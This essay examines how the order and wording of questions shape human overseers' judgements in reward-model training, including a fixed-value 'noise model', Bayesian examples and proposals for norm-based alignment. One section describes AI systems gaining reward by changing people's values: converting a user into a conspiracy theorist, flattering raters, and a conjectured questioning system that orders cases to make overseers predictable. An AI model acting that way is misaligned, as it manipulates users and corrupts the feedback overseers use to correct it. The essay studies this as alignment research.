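Repeating questions would be a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each overseer 5% to 8% of her items again, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeated judgements add $250 to a budget of $5,000. A developer could take half the repeats from cases an algorithm selected and half from cases chosen at random. If people changed their answers more often on the algorithm's cases, that would confirm the worry about active learning. None of the studies described here made this comparison with people.

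### Could inconsistency be honest indecision?

An overseer who is torn about the router might approve the request on Monday and refuse it on Thursday. Someone who thinks edge cases reveal values can say that her answers accurately show she finds the two options about equally good. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They say that if someone chooses an answer in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat that as a weak preference and train on it. A reward model trained on enough of the overseer's answers about the router would learn to give the two options similar scores.

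But developers rarely ask the same person about the same pair many times, so they usually can't tell from an answer whether the person was torn or certain.

Even asking a question many times may not separate indecision from the influence of context. Suppose the overseer judges the router request ten times, five times after a dull case and five times after the hospital attack, and approves it five times in total. If she is simply torn, her approvals should split about evenly between the two contexts. If the previous case is influencing her, she might approve four times after the dull case and once after the attack. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the kidney pairs, so any influence of the previous pair could have looked like random variation. Developers who repeat questions should therefore also check whether the answers vary with the preceding case.

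Another remedy is to let people say they are unsure. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this, citing survey research in which the pattern of answers changed dramatically once people could say "I don't know". But an algorithm that looks for close calls would then get few verdicts. In simulations in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026), the respondent often declined to answer near the line, and algorithms that sought out uncertainty got answers to only about 20% of their questions. Algorithms that allowed for refusals asked about cases further from the line and got answers to about 40%.

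The refusals are also useful because they help show where a person has no clear preference. If many overseers are unsure about the router, the developer could train the chatbot to ask the man a question or offer only the manufacturer's reset instructions. That would respect the overseers' indecision better than training on whichever answer they happened to give.

### Asking questions that people can answer

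Algorithms can also select questions that people find easier. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would divide the possibilities in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart. A popular method called volume removal tends to select questions like this. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question whose options are identical gets the highest possible score under that method.

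They propose a criterion with two parts:

expected information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty when answering

If the owner would have to guess no matter what her values were, the two parts are equal and her answer gives no information about those values. The Bayesian algorithm in the kidney simulations uses the same calculation, which may explain why errors on close pairs affected it less.

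The method learned faster than volume removal in simulations, and people who used it with a real robot found its questions easier. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), argues that a robot must ask questions people can answer accurately to perform well. A newer method, in *Beyond Labels* (2026), has people rank several items or pick one from a set, and weighs the information from each question against the effort of answering.

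This approach sacrifices precision near the threshold. Suppose requests have risk scores from 0 to 100, and an overseer's threshold for refusal is either 20 or 80. A request at 50 should be easy for her in both cases, and her answer provides almost a full bit of information. Now suppose the algorithm has narrowed the threshold down to either 49 or 51. The same request is now a close call, and she might approve it 45% of the time if her threshold is 49 and 55% if it is 51. Her answer would then provide only about 0.007 bits, so the developer would need more than a hundred such answers to tell which threshold is right. Bıyık and colleagues recommend stopping once the expected information no longer justifies asking another question, which would leave the narrow range around the threshold unexplored.

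That hardly matters for the robot, because 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second are almost the same speed. It matters more for the man with the router, who either gets into the network or doesn't, even when an overseer finds the reasons for helping and refusing evenly balanced. If the developer stops asking about such requests, whether he gets help will depend on how the reward model extrapolates from easier cases.

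The criterion also measures how easy a question is to answer with a formula that assumes people have fixed values and hesitate only between options of similar worth. It does not test whether an answer would change with different wording or a different previous case. The order of cases influenced philosophers who said they had stable opinions about the trolley problem as much as it influenced the others, so someone can feel sure of an answer that depends partly on that order.

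Easy questions may also give people less reason to reconsider. In the earlier example, the overseer changed her mind about the router because the laptop case exposed a conflict in her verdicts. An algorithm that avoided hard cases might never have shown her the router request. Her answers would have been more stable, but she would not have discovered that she was unwilling to apply her rule about ownership.

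## What the answers can show about a fixed objective

An overseer refuses the router request just after judging the hospital attack. She might have refused it on any day, or the attack may have made her suspicious for a few minutes or changed her mind about such requests for good. A developer who trains a reward model on her refusal has to make some assumption about the attack's influence, and using the standard formula means assuming there was none.

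### Three models of an answer

Let θ stand for an overseer's values, q for the question, a for her answer and h for the history, meaning everything she saw and answered earlier in the session. In the noise model, which developers normally use, her answer depends only on her values, the question and chance:

P(a | θ, q)

In the reporting model, her values stay the same, but the history affects how she turns them into an answer:

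P(a | θ, q, h)

In the change model, the history alters her values, and she answers from the new ones:

θ′ = f(θ, h), and then P(a | θ′, q)

Someone who thinks that edge cases reveal values can accept either the noise model or the reporting model. The change model fits the reflection view if different histories eventually lead her to the same θ′, and is closer to the construction view if they don't. (Krantz, who suspected that people have nothing to maximise, might object to putting a θ in any of them.)

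Suppose a developer gives two hypotheses about an overseer a probability of 0.5 each. If she is lenient, she wants the chatbot to help people into devices unless something suggests theft. If she is strict, she wants proof of ownership. On an ordinary day, a lenient overseer refuses the router request with probability 0.1 and a strict one with probability 0.8. When this overseer refuses it, the noise model gives

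P(strict, given refusal) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

But she has just judged the hospital attack, which raises the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.9. The correct figure is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

More answers can make the mistake worse, because the errors the attack causes all push in the same direction, while random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose she is lenient, judges ten similar requests while the attack still influences her, and refuses five. In the noise model, each refusal multiplies the odds that she is strict by 8, and each approval multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. After ten answers the odds are about 18 to 1, so the developer is 95% sure of the wrong hypothesis. With the correct probabilities, each refusal multiplies the odds by only 1.8 and each approval by 0.2, and the chance that she is strict falls below 1%.

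### Why one session is not enough

The developer could avoid this mistake by including the history in the calculation, but it would still be unclear whether the attack had changed the overseer's values or only her answers.

Suppose each request has a risk score, and the overseer normally refuses those above 60. After the hospital attack she refuses everything above 50. In the change model, her threshold has moved to 50. In the reporting model, it is still 60, but the attack makes every request look ten points riskier than it did before. Both models predict that she will refuse the router request at 55, and they agree about every other request too. The same is true in general. For any change model, there is a reporting model in which

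P(a | θ, q, h) = P(a | f(θ, h), q)

so the two give every possible answer in the session the same probability. Asking more questions in that session cannot separate them. Yet the developer should act differently depending on which is correct. If only her reporting changed, the chatbot should learn the threshold of 60. If her values changed, 50 is what she now believes, and the developer has to decide whether the earlier or the later version of her counts.

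People sometimes change their answers even though they themselves have not changed. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI system assesses them, because they believe it values analytical qualities. An employer who saw only the answers could not tell whether the candidates had become more analytical. Overseers may do something similar. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, cites research in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

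### What other evidence adds

Randomising the order of the cases tests the noise model. If overseers refuse the router request more often after the hospital attack than after a dull case about passwords, the earlier case is affecting their answers. But both of the other models predict that difference, so finding it wouldn't show which of them is right.

Randomising also produces an average that may not be the right answer. If half the overseers are lenient and half are strict, the figures above imply that 45% refuse the router request after the dull case and 70% refuse it after the attack. If each case comes first in half the sessions, 57.5% refuse overall, so a majority is against helping. If the attack comes first in fewer than one session in five, a majority is in favour. One could argue for putting the dull case first because most real requests don't arrive just after a hospital attack,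 or for putting the attack first because it reminds overseers what intruders can do. The refusal rates don't show which argument is better.

The developer can learn more by having the overseers return, say, two weeks later to judge new requests like the router one, without the hospital attack. If the two groups now refuse equally often, the attack did not change their values permanently, although it may have done so temporarily. If the gap remains, a change in values becomes more likely. The requests should be new because someone who sees the same one again may just repeat the answer she remembers.

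Behaviour outside the session is better evidence still, since it need not involve the same question or scale. Vicente and Matute, in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, randomly assigned 199 people to do a classification task with or without an AI assistant that made systematic mistakes, then tested them without it on both new and familiar items. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that people who had worked with the assistant went on making its mistakes, although people did the task well unaided. By contrast, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that a bias in people's judgements of emotion rose from 50.5% to 55.28% while they worked with a biased AI system. That increase alone does not show whether they would have judged differently afterwards.

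Those tasks were about perception, and the medical one had correct answers. A comparable test for an overseer might be what she advises when a friend asks for help getting into a router, or how she votes on a written policy for a chatbot she uses herself. But these situations have their own contexts. If she refuses in the session and helps her friend, the developer might conclude either that the session distorted her answer or that the friendship did.

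### Values and biases cannot both be read off behaviour

Delayed repetition is informative only if we assume that values last longer than passing influences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because even a developer who knew what an overseer would do in every possible situation could not work out her values from that alone.

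They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is then

π = p(R)

The developer observes π and has to work out both p and R, but many pairs of p and R give the same π. The overseer may care about privacy and about people locked out of their own devices, with the hospital attack biasing her towards refusing. She could also be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, including refusing the router request after the attack and granting it after the dull case. She could want nothing at all and behave this way out of habit. Or she could want the opposite of everything in the first description and always choose the option that is worst by her own standards. All four descriptions predict every answer she will ever give, whatever order the cases come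 in.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only a few characters, so the description with opposite values is about as simple as the sensible one. The descriptions in which she wants nothing, or wants whatever she does, are among the simplest. A realistic description is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For instance, it would have to explain why random numbers seemed to influence people's prices more for chocolate than for wine in the experiment by Ariely and colleagues. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic descriptions are longer but do not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

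*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two, compares this with two physical theories that will always make identical predictions. Scientists can use either theory, so it makes no practical difference which is true. With values it does matter, because a chatbot would protect privacy if it thought the overseer valued it, and violate privacy if it thought she valued the opposite.

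The result is consistent with people knowing what others want. People judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. The formula for reward models includes one such assumption, that people are more likely to choose what they value more. This rules out the overseer who always chooses the worst option, but the developer cannot tell from it whether her suspicion after the hospital attack is a bias or part of what she values.

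The developer could ask her, but her assessment of her own reasoning may also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds when the researchers argued for the other side. The developer could instead stipulate that her real values are those she would reach through reflective equilibrium. That is reasonable, but it is a decision about which verdicts should count, and the developer cannot settle it from the record of her answers.

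### Changing people's answers on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the unusual approach of trying to make people's answers fit the formulas that developers use, and assumed that this would not change people's values.

Participants compared short paths in a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts eight moves away. One path spends three moves collecting two coins and ends nine moves from the destination, with a score of −1 so far and a best possible final score of 40. Another path goes three moves straight towards the destination, has scored −3 and can finish with 42. Someone who counts the points so far (the "partial return") prefers the coins. Someone who looks at how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions (the "regret") prefers the direct route, because its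 regret is 0 and the coin route's is 2.

In the first of three experiments, 124 people chose the path that showed "better behavior". Some saw the partial return of each path, some saw its regret, and the rest saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but seeing either measure moved people's choices towards it.

In the second, the researchers taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two measures and let them practise with feedback. Both groups then followed their measure more closely than an untrained group did. But the researchers asked the group trained on partial return which path had the highest "score so far", which is a question about arithmetic rather than preference. When the researchers trained other people on the same game and tested them on a new one, only the training in partial return had a significant effect. They suspect that people were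 tired after learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game.

The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. The researchers then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, and tried a question meant to make people think about how well each path was likely to turn out. The question did not significantly move choices in the intended direction, but it did move them significantly towards regret.

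Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rely on the reporting model, which is a safe assumption in their game because they taught everyone the scoring beforehand. Different wording gives people no reason to think that a coin is worth more than a point. A survey after the training also supports the assumption. People rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a seven-point scale, and the average was 4.2 for those trained on partial return and 6.3 for those trained on regret. Some of them seem to have applied a rule they only half accepted, which would be odd if the training had changed what they wanted.

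But no one has taught the overseer how many points a stranger's access to a router is worth. If a developer asks her "Which answer is safer?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?", she may report a different part of the same values, or she may start to care more about safety. The game can't show which, because the experimenters supplied the values, as programmers do for simulated overseers. A developer could find out more by asking the neutral question again a few weeks later, with new requests, and checking whether the shift in her answers had disappeared.

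### When a system gains by changing people

If values can change, an AI system may do better by changing them than by satisfying them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he is shown at minus 100 points, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives 100 points to each one after that. After three, the system is 100 points ahead. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him, as long as it plans at least three steps ahead.

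Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change once and not change back. If the best long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Limiting the system to planning one step ahead does not reliably solve the problem. For example, clickbait earns an immediate reward, and only a system that plans further ahead would account for how clickbait makes people trust recommendations less.

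Judging everything by the person's original values can entrench those values. A therapy chatbot that learned what Charlie wanted while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might keep encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them. It can also backfire. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

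Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets, including a person's values at the start, at the end and at each moment. They find that each one either encourages influence the person may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious target allows only actions that every version of the person would find at least as good as inaction, so in Bob's case the system does nothing. The mathematics also does not determine which version of Bob should have authority. The numbers could be exactly the same if the system were introducing him to difficult music that he came to love, and most people would approve of that.

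They think ordinary RLHF comes closest to judging by a person's final values, because overseers rate an answer after reading it. A model can then earn higher ratings by flattering them or sounding authoritative. The choice of questions may create a similar incentive, depending on how a developer trains the algorithm that chooses them. Active learning normally picks one question at a time and isn't designed to change anyone. But suppose a developer trained a questioning system over thousands of sessions and rewarded it for predicting overseers' later answers. If people refuse nearly everything after the hospital attack, the system could raise its score by always asking about the attack first. This is a conjecture, but it only requires that order effects make some answers easier to predict.

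### Norms for a role

One way to avoid choosing between versions of a person is to stop treating her preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. An overseer who judges whether an answer is helpful or harmless is assessing it as a piece of assistance, not saying what she would like for herself, much as she might call a knife good without wanting one. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy having a chatbot write copyrighted stories for them. The developer can learn from this what users would enjoy, but not whether the chatbot should write the stories.

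On this account, the overseer has no "true reward function" in her head for the developer to recover. Her verdict on the router is evidence about how a good assistant should treat someone whose story it cannot check. Whether her reasons for the verdict are good then matters more than whether she held it before anyone asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a good assistant recognises hard choices and does not pretend to know which option is best. The chatbot might tell the man that it can't confirm the router is his and offer the manufacturer's reset instructions.

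Relying on norms does not remove the influence of the questions, because people still have to judge what the norms should be. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, the order of the trolley cases affected how many philosophers endorsed a general moral principle, although the result did not replicate in their larger study. The advantage of norms is that people can argue about them in public. An overseer can explain why she rejects a written rule about routers, and others can answer her, but she cannot do this with a score inside a reward model. Individual preferences still matter, because a good assistant has to find out what the person it is helping wants.

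### Governing how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, still takes people's preferences into account but treats changes in them as something to control. It lets a system pursue a person's well-being only within five constraints. The system should not set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments. She should endorse the result when she looks back on it. There should be limits on how far and how fast the system changes her preferences. The system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

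The limit on influence is the easiest to apply to questioning. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have had under some baseline:

distance(preferences with the system, preferences under the baseline) ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference allowed at any one time. A second limit applies to the total over the whole period. In the earlier example, 45% of overseers refused the router request after a dull case and 70% did after the hospital attack. If the dull case is the baseline and δ is ten percentage points, the developer would have to take the attack out of the sequence.

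That would protect the overseers from an arbitrary push, but it would also block the change if the attack had taught them something. Kanwal and Tran leave others to decide the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the limits. They concede that comparing people with what they would have wanted if left alone is a poor standard when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Requiring later endorsement also has a familiar weakness, because Bob the conspiracy theorist is happy with what happened to him. The limits on influence and on factual error are partly meant to catch such cases. Kanwal and Tran only sketch the problem, and they have not yet tested their sketch on people.

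### Where a fixed objective is close enough

Developers have good reasons to keep the noise model where they can. It is simple, and the alternatives need much more data. A thousand requests form nearly a million ordered pairs, so nobody could measure how the answer to each request depends on even the one just before it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also means that a developer who stops assuming fixed values has to assume something else, which could be worse.

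The approximation does little harm when history has little effect on how strongly an answer favours one hypothesis over the other. Suppose the hospital attack had raised the chance of refusal only from 0.1 to 0.12 for the lenient overseer and from 0.8 to 0.82 for the strict one. The correct probability that the overseer was strict would then be 0.87, and a developer who ignored the attack would calculate 0.89, an error too small to matter in most uses.

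Most ordinary requests are probably like this, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept as much for cases where one answer is clearly better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace preferences as the general target, but they still think a single score can suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people know roughly how they would trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Kanwal and Tran would allow simpler models for systems whose influence is limited and brief. The approximation should also work for the extreme request to attack a hospital, which nearly everyone refuses whatever they saw before it. The trolley experiments suggest that the approximation is safer for ranking requests than for deciding where refusals should start.

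The noise model is least safe for borderline requests, rare ones and those that set two principles against each other, which are also the requests on which developers most want human guidance. A developer can find out which requests are affected by taking a sample, varying the preceding case at random and measuring how much the verdicts change. Where they hardly change, the noise model is adequate. But this test checks only the effects of what the developer varies, so it would miss the influence of a guide that every overseer had read.
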